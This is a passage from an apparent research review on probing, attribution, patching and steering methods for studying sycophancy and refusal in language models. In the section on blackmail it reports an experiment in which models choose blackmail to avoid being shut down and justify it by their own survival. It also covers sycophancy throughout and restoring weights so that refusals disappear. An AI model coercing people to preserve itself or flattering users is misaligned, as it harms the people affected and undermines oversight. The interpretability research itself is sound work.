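If activations at the end of the prompt already predict the reply, the outcome may be set before the model starts writing. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, tested this in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by training small neural networks to predict six features of the reply from the prompt's activations. These included its length, the animal a story would feature, the answer the model would choose after explaining its reasoning, and whether the model would judge a factual claim correctly. The predictions beat the baselines for all six features, and also on datasets not used to train the networks.

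The researchers also tested the predictions for two of the features as the reply progressed. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as an initial plan, followed by a focus on local wording and then a clearer view of the outcome.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a probe's success at predicting later text doesn't show that the model planned it. A probe could predict far ahead in the output of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, though this task requires no plan. They count a representation as a plan only if it causes a later word or concept and also shapes the text leading up to it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" must already represent "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". Qwen-3 with 14 billion parameters usually managed this, and switching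 off its features for "accountant" and similar words made "an" less likely. Smaller versions often failed. When completing rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the line to lead up to it.

Models can also encode information about later text without using it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that most of the open models it tested, with up to 70 billion parameters, encoded information about an upcoming rhyme at the line break. But what they wrote depended on the last word of the previous line, not on what they had encoded at the break.

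How far ahead activations predict the reply depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) found this in *Internal Planning in Language Models* by comparing grammar with path-finding. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer throughout its reasoning. On knowledge questions, the first few tokens already gave a rough indication of the answer. When the model had to work out whether a digit appeared an odd or even number of times, probe accuracy stayed at about 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then reached 97%.

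In open-ended writing, much of a model's apparent foresight may come from the text so far. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories. Probes predicted, at least four events ahead, whether an event would change a character, a relationship or the outside world. But they clearly outperformed predictors that used only the text when predicting the next event, not later ones.

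### Early signals and gradual commitment

*Sycophantic Anchors* reports that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning. Probes were 55% to 68% accurate at the end of the prompt and 73% to 78% accurate at the anchor. This is compatible with the early predictions that Dong and colleagues found, although the two results seem to conflict.

One reason is that Dong and colleagues always had the model choose its most probable next token. Each prompt then leads to only one reply, so the outcome is fixed in advance whether or not a probe can detect it. The sycophancy study sampled its replies, so the same prompt could lead to either outcome.

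Even with sampling, a probe can make useful predictions before the outcome is determined. Suppose V₀ is 0.3 for half the prompts and 0.7 for the other half. A probe that identifies which half each prompt belongs to can predict the outcome correctly 70% of the time, although both outcomes are still possible for every prompt. As the model writes, V moves towards 0 or 1 and the best possible accuracy approaches 100%.

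Rising probe accuracy doesn't prove that the outcome was undecided earlier. In the digit-counting task, a model that counts reliably will reach the same answer in nearly every rollout, so V hardly changes from start to finish. The probe's accuracy still jumps at the end, because the activations don't contain the answer until the model has worked it out. The sycophancy probe at the end of the prompt also can't identify which sentence will be the anchor, because every sentence in a conversation follows the same prompt.

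V₀ gives a more direct answer. Kortukov and colleagues sampled ten replies to each prompt from four reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They tested six behaviours, including sycophancy in replies about the quarrels from "Am I the Asshole". Depending on the model and behaviour, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced some replies with the behaviour and some without it. These figures are probably too low, because ten samples will usually miss an outcome that has a 2% probability.

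Kortukov and colleagues then estimated V after every sentence and trained probes to predict it. The probes identified the more likely outcome 64% to 91% of the time. Probes trained only on finished answers did much worse, especially early in the reasoning. A direction that detects sycophancy in completed text may therefore be a poor predictor of whether a reply will become sycophantic. They also used their predictions to choose between candidate sentences during generation.

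The evidence therefore suggests that a model often has a tendency to give in before it starts writing, and that the words it samples then strengthen or reverse that tendency, although some prompts settle the outcome in advance. These sycophancy experiments don't show whether the early tendency is a plan, because none of them tested whether it shapes the sentences that lead up to the agreement.

### Blackmail plans and persuaded listeners

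Macar and colleagues used rollouts to study a scenario in which a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Blackmail is coercion more than manipulation, but the method would work for either. Four models wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which seem to explain the decision.

Simply comparing rollouts made every kind of sentence look about equally important. One problem is that an idea can reappear later in a rollout after the sentence that first expressed it is removed, so the researchers resampled until the idea stayed out. Statements about survival disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had a larger effect. Survival, the stated motive, was apparently more a justification for the blackmail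 than a cause of it.

When the outcome is a change in someone else's mind, researchers also have to study the listener. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B to predict whether the listener in a conversation had been persuaded, using training conversations from GPT-4o. They then applied the probes after each turn of other conversations, including some in which one person asked another to donate to charity.

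In the human conversations, which averaged 20 turns, the probes were most accurate at turns 8 to 12, when listeners usually said whether they would donate. In shorter conversations between models, accuracy peaked in the last one or two turns. In one human conversation, the predicted chance of persuasion fell sharply when the listener said "I just can't see doing that", but rose again at "Have a nice day!" because the probe misclassified a friendly goodbye as agreement.

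These probes find the turn at which a listener reveals a decision, which may come well after the argument that caused it. Most of the original conversations ended in persuasion, so the researchers used GPT-4.1 to produce more unsuccessful ones. As a result, the probes may partly have detected machine-written text. The conversations were requests for donations, which are ordinary persuasion, so the results don't show that the probes can recognise manipulation.

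Estimating V would help identify which argument changed the listener's mind, but it would require replaying the conversation many times from the same point. This wouldn't work with a person, who would remember the arguments from earlier replays. Researchers could use a model as the listener instead, but they would have to check that it responds to manipulation as people do.

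## Attributing a whole response to its prompt and to model components

If a model agrees that Bishkek is in Germany, the cause may be a sentence in the prompt, such as the user's claim to be a professor. It may also be a component inside the model, such as an attention head that carries the user's opinion to later tokens. Attribution methods score each candidate cause by how much it contributed to the reply. Researchers could remove each candidate and sample new replies, but this would take a lot of compute because a model may have a thousand attention heads. Most attribution methods therefore measure how probable the original reply remains when a candidate is removed, rather than measuring the trait itself, such as flattery.

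### Removing sentences from the prompt

The logarithm of a reply's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, call this the sequence log-probability. If it falls when researchers remove a sentence from the prompt, that sentence had made the reply more probable. The model can compute every token's probability in a single pass over the shortened prompt followed by the original reply, so the calculation needs no sampling and no judge.

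Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate the effects of all the sentences together. They keep or drop each sentence at random, compute the probability p of the original reply, and repeat this with other random selections. Then they fit a linear model to the log odds:

log [p / (1 − p)] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is in the prompt and 0 if not, and the weight wᵢ is the sentence's attribution score. For a long reply p is tiny, so the log odds are almost exactly log p. A statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so the fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, which keeps the number of passes low. In one example, 32 random selections were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

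In tests on question answering and news summaries with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite with 32 selections matched or outperformed four alternatives, including attention weights and removing one sentence at a time. It also ranked malicious instructions hidden in a document as the most influential part of the text more than 95% of the time.

A linear model can't represent a sentence whose effect depends on another sentence. Suppose the professor's claim about Bishkek raises the log odds of the reply by 1 on its own and by 3 when the professor also mentions their job, while mentioning the job alone has no effect. A linear model fitted to all four combinations gives the claim a weight of 2 and the job a weight of 1. These weights don't show that the job matters only alongside the claim.

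ContextCite needs new passes for every reply. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid this with a method called AT2. When a model writes a token, each attention head assigns weights to the earlier tokens, which determine how much information it takes from each. Averaging these weights over all heads predicts the effect of removing a sentence well in some models and badly in others. AT2 instead learns a coefficient θ for each head:

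score of sentence s = θ₁A₁(s) + θ₂A₂(s) + … + θ_H A_H(s)

A_h(s) is the total weight that head h gives to the tokens of s, averaged over the tokens of the reply. Learning the coefficients took about 64,000 passes, as many as ContextCite would need for 2,000 replies at 32 selections each. After that, scoring a reply took less than half as long as one pass, with accuracy comparable to methods that use many passes per reply. AT2 can also attribute an answer to sentences in the model's reasoning, which would be useful for studying how that reasoning leads a model to agree.

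The choice of method affects the scores even when the target is the same. Admoni and colleagues attributed sequence log-probabilities both by hiding random tokens and by using gradients. They then trained models to give explanations that depended on the same prompt words as their answers. Improvements measured by one method did not carry over to the other.

### When wording outweighs the trait

Every token counts towards the log-probability of a reply, whether or not it relates to the trait. Suppose a user writes, "I'm opening a kombucha bar. I've put my life savings into it. What do you think?" The model's reply mentions kombucha once and contains ten flattering words. Removing the sentence about kombucha lowers the log-probability of the word "kombucha" by 3 nats (units of the natural logarithm), making the word about 20 times less probable. Removing the sentence about savings lowers the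 log-probability of each flattering word by 0.2 nats, or 2 nats in total.

The kombucha sentence scores 3 and the savings sentence scores 2. These scores correctly explain why the model wrote those exact words, but they would lead a developer who wants to know why the reply was flattering to the wrong sentence. The problem can get worse in longer replies, because they usually contain more names, numbers and technical terms that depend on the prompt.

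ContextCite's results don't resolve this objection. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested how well its scores predict changes in the probability of the original wording, so a method could do perfectly on their tests and still miss the cause of a trait.

Scoring the original reply can also hide the prompt's influence on later sentences. Suppose the model tells the professor, "Yes, Bishkek is in Germany. It's a fine example of a German city." If researchers remove the professor's claim from the prompt, the first sentence becomes very improbable, but the second stays about as probable as before because it follows naturally from the first. If the model wrote a fresh reply to the shortened prompt, it would probably write neither sentence.

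### Contrasting replies and judged rollouts

Researchers can cancel much of the irrelevant wording by comparing two replies to the same prompt, one with the trait and one without. The target becomes the difference in their log-probabilities:

log p(flattering reply | x) − log p(candid reply | x)

Suppose a candid reply about the bar also mentions kombucha once, and removing the prompt's sentence about savings raises the total log-probability of the reply's critical words by 0.5 nats.

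| Sentence removed | Fall in log-probability of the flattering reply | Fall in log-probability of the candid reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm opening a kombucha bar." | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| "I've put my life savings into it." | 2.0 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

The savings sentence now gets all the credit. OpenAI's attribution of misaligned completions to sparse features uses the same kind of contrast. But the cancellation works only if the two replies share their content. If the candid reply never mentioned kombucha, the kombucha sentence would still score 3. The contrast could also isolate hedging, by comparing a claim with the same claim plus "possibly". It could isolate an omission by comparing the fitness assistant's advice with the same advice plus a warning about excessive exercise.

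Judged rollouts measure the trait more directly. Researchers remove a sentence from the prompt, sample new replies and have a judge model score them for the trait. The replies can use any wording, so a rare word has no special influence. However, this method takes much more computation. With 200 rollouts per condition, testing 20 sentences takes 4,200 judged replies, including 200 for the full prompt. A linear fit to two contrasting replies might take 64 passes through the model and no judging.

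The judge's question may also stop making sense once researchers remove a sentence from the prompt. Without the professor's claim, the model has no view to defer to, so no reply can count as sycophantic agreement. Researchers would instead have to ask the judge whether the reply places Bishkek in Germany, and use that question for both versions of the prompt.

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed by learning scores for all the candidates at once instead of testing each one separately. At each step, they intervene on the model according to the current scores, sample replies and have a judge grade them. They then adjust the scores to make highly graded replies more likely. Using a judge that graded replies for refusal, they found that restoring 1% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's weights to their values before instruction training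 was enough to remove refusals.

### Patching one attention head at a time

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, in *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, an early workshop paper, avoid judges when choosing where to steer because their verdicts are costly and coarse. The full version of the method, Generative Causal Mediation, appeared in February 2026. It uses contrasting replies to find the attention heads through which a change in the prompt affects a long reply. For sycophancy it works as follows:

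1. Write 50 pairs of prompts that differ in one word. Each prompt presents a haiku, says "I love this haiku" or "I hate this haiku", and asks for a critique.
2. Have the model answer every prompt in up to about 128 tokens. It mostly praises the haiku if the user loves it and criticises it if the user hates it.
3. Run the model on the "love" prompt again, but replace the output of one attention head with that head's output on the "hate" prompt. This is called patching.
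4. Compute how strongly the patched model favours the critical reply over the praising one.
5. Repeat this for every head and every pair, and rank the heads.
6. Steer the heads at the top of the ranking while the model writes new replies.

The score in step 4 is the indirect effect:

IE(head) = log p(critical reply | "love" prompt, patched head) − log p(praising reply | "love" prompt, patched head)

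Suppose that without any patch the critical reply has a log-probability of −160 and the praising reply −90, a difference of −70. Patching head A changes them to −157 and −92, so its score is −65. Patching head B changes them to −160.5 and −90, so its score is −70.5. Head A ranks higher because patching it moved the model 5 nats towards the critical reply, whereas patching head B moved it 0.5 nats away. The formula doesn't subtract the unpatched difference, but this doesn't affect the ranking because that difference is the same for every head.

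Patching every head separately takes many passes. A faster version, attribution patching, approximates each head's effect from gradients, as OpenAI's method does for sparse features, and scores all the heads with two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts.

### How well the selected heads steered

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested the method on three models with about 11 to 14 billion parameters. Besides sycophancy, they tried making the models refuse harmless requests or answer in verse. They compared three ways of choosing heads: by patching, at random, and by how well a probe could distinguish the two kinds of example from each head's activations.

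They also steered the model in three ways. Difference-of-means steering uses a direction computed from each head's outputs. Mean steering replaces the head's output with a scaled average from the "hate" prompts. Learned steering trains a small transformation to produce the critical replies. A steered reply counted as a success only if the judge strongly agreed that it offered more criticism or suggestions than the unsteered one, and gave it full marks for relevance and fluency. The table shows success rates for sycophancy, averaged over 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads.

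| Model and type of steering | Heads chosen by patching | Heads chosen by probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B, difference of means | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Qwen-14B, mean | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Qwen-14B, learned | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| OLMo-13B, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| OLMo-13B, mean | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-13B, learned | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| SOLAR-10.7B, difference of means | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
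| SOLAR-10.7B, mean | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| SOLAR-10.7B, learned | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Patching beat random selection in every row, but random heads did surprisingly well. In Qwen-14B, they reached 0.64 with difference-of-means steering, compared with 0.78 for patching. Steering a random 3% of the heads could succeed on every haiku. The averages somewhat understate the value of good selection, because one of the twelve head counts included every head, which makes selection irrelevant.

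Probes did as well as patching for Qwen with mean steering and for SOLAR with learned steering, and clearly better for SOLAR with mean steering. Across all three tasks, they matched or beat patching in 9 of 27 combinations of model, task and type of steering. The overall averages were 0.40 for patching, 0.34 for probes and 0.27 for random heads. Attribution patching, an approximation that takes less compute, also averaged 0.40.

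Probes can be a poor way to choose components because, as Genadi and colleagues found, components that reveal a behaviour don't always affect it. *COMPASS* (2026), a study of correct and incorrect reasoning, found that probes could predict correctness from many attention heads, but only a few heads changed the answer. *ChainSearch* (2026) chose heads by how well their activations separated two classes of reasoning, and these heads had no consistent advantage over random ones.

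The haiku test also has a flaw that better selection can't fix, which is that a steered model can become more critical without becoming more honest. Patching finds the heads that carry the user's opinion, and steering them makes the model behave as though that opinion were negative. A model that criticises a haiku because the user hates it is still telling the user what they want to hear. In one example, the unsteered model praised a haiku's traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern, although the lines have 2, 5 and 5 syllables. The steered model criticised the links between the images but didn't mention the syllables.

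The same steering also transferred poorly to prompts in which experts share an opinion. Its success rate fell to between 10% and 30%, compared with 40% to 80% for refusal on new prompts. The judge's question about criticism and suggestions may not suit conversations about opinions, which could explain part of the drop.

Steering the smallest effective sets of heads tended to cause the largest losses on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Steering every head weakly often worked about as well on the haikus and reduced MMLU scores only slightly, although it sometimes made replies less fluent or relevant.

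### Following a steering vector through the model

Patching can also show how a steering vector produces its effect. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, extended it to whole replies. They give the steered and unsteered models the same text and compare the next token each would produce at every position. Where the tokens differ, they compute how strongly the model favors the steered one. They use gradients to estimate how much each connection between components contributes to this difference, and average the estimates over positions and replies.

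A circuit is a set of connections that accounts for a behaviour. In three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, about 10% of the connections after the steered layer were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect of steering refusal. Refusal vectors computed by three different methods pointed in rather different directions, with cosines between 0.10 and 0.42, but their circuits shared about 90% of their connections.

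This traces an effect that the researchers created. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, test whether the model uses the same circuit on its own by splitting the computation in Qwen2.5-7B at a trait vector. They look for a reconstruction circuit, whose connections feed the vector's layer and produce the activity along the vector, and a transmission circuit, which carries changes in that activity to the output. Their September 2026 study covers refusal and sycophancy.

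The coordinate of an activation h along the trait vector v is z = v · h, where v is scaled to length 1. Each activation in this model has 3,584 numbers, so this single coordinate is a very small part of the information an activation can hold.

The researchers evaluate a circuit by comparing a clean run with a corrupted one, in which they have removed or changed the behaviour. Let m be a measure of the behaviour. They compute

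faithfulness = [m(only the circuit clean) − m(corrupted)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

necessity = [m(clean) − m(only the circuit corrupted)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

Faithfulness measures how well a circuit reproduces the behaviour by itself, and necessity measures how much of the behaviour is lost when the circuit is corrupted. The researchers call a circuit faithful if its faithfulness score is at least 85%.

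### Refusal through one coordinate

For refusal, the corrupted run had the refusal direction removed at every layer. Of the 260,956 connections before the vector, 699 were enough to reconstruct its coordinate at layer 15 with 98.8% faithfulness.

The researchers then corrupted the 3,000 connections that mattered most for the coordinate and measured the log odds that the model would refuse a harmful request. The log odds fell from 4.94 to −9.73, whereas corrupting random connections hardly changed them. When the researchers restored the coordinate at layer 15 and left the rest of the activation corrupted, the log odds rose to 4.10, recovering 94.2% of the loss.

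A transmission circuit of 8,000 connections, about 4% of those available, carried the effect of steering. The model refused 98.4% of harmful requests without steering and 3.1% when steered against refusal. It refused 9.4% when steering could act only through the circuit, and 98.4% when steering could act through everything except the circuit.

Splitting the search at the vector also described refusal more efficiently than searching for one circuit from input to output. A combined circuit of 10,699 connections had a faithfulness of 85.6%, compared with 71.1% for a direct circuit of the same size. A direct circuit with unbroken paths needed 21,605 connections to match the combined circuit's faithfulness. However, the combined circuit passed on the whole activation at layer 15, so this result doesn't show that one coordinate would be enough.

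The 94.2% figure has a similar limit, because the researchers created the corruption by removing the refusal direction and chose the connections for their effect on its coordinate. The result shows that damage to those connections acts almost entirely through that coordinate, but it doesn't show that harmful requests normally cause refusal through it alone.

### Sycophancy beyond one coordinate

For sycophancy, the researchers instructed the model to be sycophantic or not and computed two directions from the difference between the two conditions. One came from the end of the prompt at layer 15, and the other from the average over the reply at layer 20. GPT-4.1-mini scored the replies from 0 to 100 for a mixture of agreement, praise and validation.

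On 300 new questions, steering the prompt direction closed 54.5% of the gap between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic instructions. Steering the response direction closed 21.0%, and steering both closed 74.9%. The joint effect is almost the sum of the separate ones, so the two effects seem to overlap little. The comparison doesn't show that the prompt matters more than the reply, because the interventions also differed in direction, layer and how they treated the reply's first token.

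The researchers found a transmission circuit for the response direction that uses 2,998 connections, about 4% of those available. The table shows the average sycophancy score when steering could act through different parts of the model.

| Where steering could act | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (no steering) | 80.2 |
| Everywhere | 38.7 |
| Only through the circuit | 39.4 |
| Only through random connections | 79.7 |
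| Everywhere except the circuit | 80.0 |
| Everywhere except random connections | 37.0 |

The circuit therefore carried nearly all of the steering effect. Reconstructing the coordinates was much harder. For the prompt direction, a circuit with complete paths from the input needed 16,451 connections to reach 85% faithfulness. The largest circuit tested for the response direction had 14,656 connections and reached only 77.1%.

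To measure how much of the ordinary behaviour depends on the response direction, the researchers used pairs of runs that differed only in the instruction. They defined the model's preference for sycophancy as its average log-probability per token for a stored sycophantic answer minus the same average for a normal answer. This preference was 0.251 under the sycophantic instruction and −0.146 under the non-sycophantic one. They then ran the model with the sycophantic instruction but replaced parts of its layer-20 activations with values from the non-sycophantic run.

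| Replaced part of the activation | Preference for the sycophantic answer | Share of the difference removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.251 | 0% |
| Coordinate along the response direction | 0.133 | 29.7% |
| Everything except that coordinate | 0.058 | 48.5% |
| Everything | −0.070 | 80.8% |

The coordinate accounted for less than a third of the difference, which is a lot for one direction among 3,584, but the rest of the activation mattered more. The model still preferred the sycophantic answer after either partial replacement. Even replacing the whole activation didn't remove all of the difference, probably because later layers could still get information about the instruction from the prompt's unchanged activations.

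The 29.7% for sycophancy isn't directly comparable with the 94.2% for refusal. The refusal test repaired damage the researchers had caused, whereas the sycophancy test swapped values between two ordinary runs. A fair comparison would swap the refusal coordinate between matched harmful and harmless requests. The sycophancy test also measured the probability of stored answers to 64 questions, not what the model would write freely.

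### Why the steering circuit may not produce the behaviour

Steering along a direction can have a large effect even if that direction normally has a small one. Suppose a sycophantic instruction raises the coordinate along v by 1 and another coordinate by 2, and each unit adds 10 points to the sycophancy score. The instruction adds 30 points, but only 10 of them come through v. Steering that lowers the coordinate along v by 3 removes all 30 points. That whole effect passes through the components that respond to v, so the transmission circuit looks like a complete explanation, although it carries only a third of the instruction's ordinary effect. When Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu compared the prompt and response directions, they moved each coordinate by twice the natural gap.

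The circuits they found from the instructions alone support this explanation. They compared sycophantic and non-sycophantic instructions without a trait vector and traced the difference from input to output. A circuit of 9,776 connections had a necessity of about 100% but a faithfulness of only 16.9%. With about 100,000 connections, faithfulness reached 76.8%, and a model that kept only this circuit's sycophantic activity scored 75.1 for sycophancy, compared with 80.5 normally. This circuit is larger than the steering circuit partly because it starts at the input, while the steering circuit starts at layer 20.

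Sycophancy can also bypass the response direction, as a test on a much smaller set of connections shows. Corrupting the 50 connections that ranked highest under a changed instruction lowered the sycophancy score from 80.2 to 45.9, while corrupting 50 random connections lowered it to 72.0. But the top 50 connections reproduced only 8.7% of the difference in the response coordinate.

*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) separates the same two questions for a different behaviour, whether a model follows a document or its own knowledge. Adding a vector for the source's authority tests whether that direction can change the choice. To test whether it normally does, the researchers swap only the authority coordinate between prompts that cite high- and low-authority sources:

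new activation = h_low + (z_high − z_low) v

This keeps the change within the range that real prompts produce. A similar swap between the "love" and "hate" haikus would show how much of the model's praise depends on the steering direction.

Even a swap explains only the difference between the two cases it compares. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu told the model to be sycophantic, so their larger circuit includes whatever components the model uses to follow that instruction. A model that flatters users without being told to may rely on different components. The study also tested only one model.

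## Steering activations while the response is written

To steer a model, a developer needs a direction in its activations that separates, say, flattering replies from candid ones, but doesn't need to know which components normally produce the trait. The developer adds or subtracts this direction from the activations at every token as the model writes, then checks the finished reply. One well-known example of such a direction is the persona vector, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025).

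### From a description to a vector

The method starts with a trait's name and a short description of it. A language model uses these to write five pairs of system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) and a set of questions likely to bring out the trait. One prompt in each pair tells the model to show the trait, and the other tells it not to. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes pairing 20 questions with each of the ten prompts, which gives 200 combinations, and keeping another 20 questions for testing.

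A judge model scores each reply for the trait from 0 to 100. The method discards replies that did not follow their instructions, such as a candid reply to a prompt that asked for flattery. It then averages each remaining reply's activations over all its tokens. The persona vector v is the mean of these averages for replies with the trait minus the mean for replies without it.

Averaging over the reply favours differences that are present throughout the text. But v also includes anything else the opposed instructions changed, such as warmth or length.

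Every layer has its own v, so researchers try steering at several layers and keep the one where the trait changes most. Chen, Arditi and colleagues tested every fourth layer. For sycophancy, they chose layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. They add αv to the activations at the chosen layer during generation.

These directions exist before a model is trained to be an assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took vectors from early in the training of OLMo-3-7B, and they still steered the finished chat model. But vectors for different traits can interfere with each other. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that adding two together can leave both traits strong, cause one to suppress the other, or weaken both.

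### Monitoring a model and its training

The same vector can be used for monitoring. The projection v · h at the last token of the prompt measures the model's tendency towards the trait before it writes anything. In Chen, Arditi and colleagues' tests, the projection correlated with the trait score of the reply at 0.75 to 0.83. Most of that correlation came from the difference between prompts that encouraged the trait and prompts that discouraged it, so the projection is better at detecting an explicit instruction to flatter than a subtle drift towards flattery.

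Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, can also move a model along v. The size of this shift had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the model showed the trait afterwards. To screen examples before training, researchers compare each training reply with the reply the model would have written itself:

projection difference = v · (mean activation of the training reply) − v · (mean activation of the model's own reply)

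If the two projections are 3.1 and 1.8, the difference is 1.3, and the example would probably make the model more sycophantic. If the model already flatters as much as the training reply does, the difference is close to 0 and the example teaches it little that is new.

A third use is preventative steering, which adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Adding the vector makes the model more sycophantic. If this already makes the flattering replies in the training data probable, fine-tuning needs to change the model's weights less to produce them. Once the vector is removed, the model should flatter less than it would after ordinary fine-tuning.

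In November 2026, Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested preventative steering in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. Training on examples full of sycophancy or hallucination raised the level of that trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows the level after training with the strongest preventative steering.

| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
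| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

Preventative steering therefore removed only part of what the models had learned. Tang and colleagues brought both traits below 6% by subtracting the vector during generation, but they used the original models, which already had little of either trait, so the two methods can't be ranked on these figures.

The steering also changed untargeted behaviour. Scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, moved by at most 2.1 points and coherence held steady. But in Qwen2.5-7B the hallucination vector cut the success rate of harmful requests on one safety test from 72.3% to 4.4%, a much larger change than the one in hallucination. Part of this drop may be a reversal of earlier damage, because the hallucination examples had made the models easier to misuse. The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, and results differed between safety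 tests. In Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one test, while a second test showed a slight improvement. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be noise.

### Why a constant push changes a whole reply

Adding αv makes some next tokens a little more probable and others a little less. Suppose a reply has 20 places where the model could add a compliment, each with a probability of 0.10. If adding αv increases the log odds by 1 at each place, the probability rises to 0.23. The chance of five or more compliments then rises from 4% to 51%, although the model will still most likely leave out the compliment at any single place.

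Steering mostly raises the probability of words that the model might have written anyway. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) steered four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters towards 50 concepts. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability added by steering went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already the most likely.

The calculation above treats the 20 choices as independent, but each word affects the words after it. A reply that opens with "What a brilliant plan" is less likely to continue with a list of flaws. An early push can therefore keep affecting the reply after it stops. Athmaram, Rao and Ma showed this in *What MoE Routing Controls* (November 2026), using Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer sends a token to a few of its 128 small networks, called experts. They raised the priority of chosen experts instead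 of adding a vector.

The researchers used prompts that ended with a colon in computer code, where the model would normally write a data type such as "int" next. They favoured the experts that usually process the colon in clock times. The model then wrote digits, and how many digits it wrote depended on which of the next 12 tokens they steered.

| Steered tokens | Share of the text that is digits |
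|---|---|
| None | 0.085 |
| First token | 0.21 |
| First four tokens | 0.60 |
| All tokens after the fourth | 0.41 |
| Every token | 0.79 |

Steering only the first four tokens produced 73% of the full effect. Those tokens make up a third of the text, so the later, unsteered tokens must also have included many digits.

A push towards a topic did not persist in this way. Steering towards religion made religious words about seven times as likely as a random push did, but their probability was still less than 1%. Steering towards money also made money words more likely, but they stayed at about 1% of the text. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that one digit makes another likely, which is not true of words about money.

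Flattery and hedging may behave more like the digits, because a reply usually keeps the tone it starts with. This is a guess, since the experiment tested neither trait and covered only 12 tokens of text. The experiment also doesn't show why the effect persists after steering stops. The digits already in the text could sustain it, and so could the altered activations of the steered tokens, which still affect later tokens through attention. Giving the first four tokens to an unsteered model as ordinary text would show how much of the effect comes from the text alone.

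### Borrowing a sceptic

A vector made for another purpose can also reduce sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) took vectors from a public library of roles a model can play. Each vector is the difference between the model's average activation in a role and its average activation as an ordinary assistant. They compared three critical roles (sceptic, judge and devil's advocate) with a vector made from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. They tested the vectors on 300 philosophical questions in which the user gave an opinion and the model chose between two answers.

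On average, the three role vectors lowered the log odds of choosing the user's answer 68% as much as the targeted vector did in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B. The role vectors were nearly at right angles to the targeted vector, so the researchers had not just found the same direction again.

In Qwen, random vectors of the same size, used as a control, reduced sycophancy by a third to a half as much as the role vectors did, so much of the effect behind the 98% may come from disturbing the model in any direction. In Gemma, random vectors did very little, which makes the 68% more convincing than the 98%.

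The sceptic vector lowered Gemma's rate of sycophantic answers by 9.6 percentage points, from about 60% to about 50%. A model that ignored the user's opinion would score 50%, but so would one that always chose the first answer, because every question appeared with its answers in both orders. Unsteered Gemma already chose the first answer 93% of the time.

A vector that reduces agreement could simply make a model contrarian. Kelkar and colleagues checked for this with eight true and eight false claims. Qwen gave the correct fact every time when steered towards the sceptic or the judge. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because a model that wrongly disputed 30% of true claims would still have about a 6% chance of getting all eight true claims right. Buchan's agreement vector did weaken agreement with established facts.

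Some replies sounded more critical even though the model's position hadn't changed. In one example, Gemma told a user defending empiricism that it "must respectfully disagree", but its choice between the two answers stayed the same. A judge that scored only tone would have counted this as a success.

A role's effect is also hard to predict from its name. Steering towards a peacekeeper or a collaborator did not reliably increase sycophancy. The scientist and contrarian vectors reduced it in both models, but Gemma had to be steered towards these roles and Qwen away from them. Anyone who borrows a vector therefore has to test its sign and strength on sycophancy data, which reduces the benefit of borrowing it.

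### Lost coherence and three attention heads

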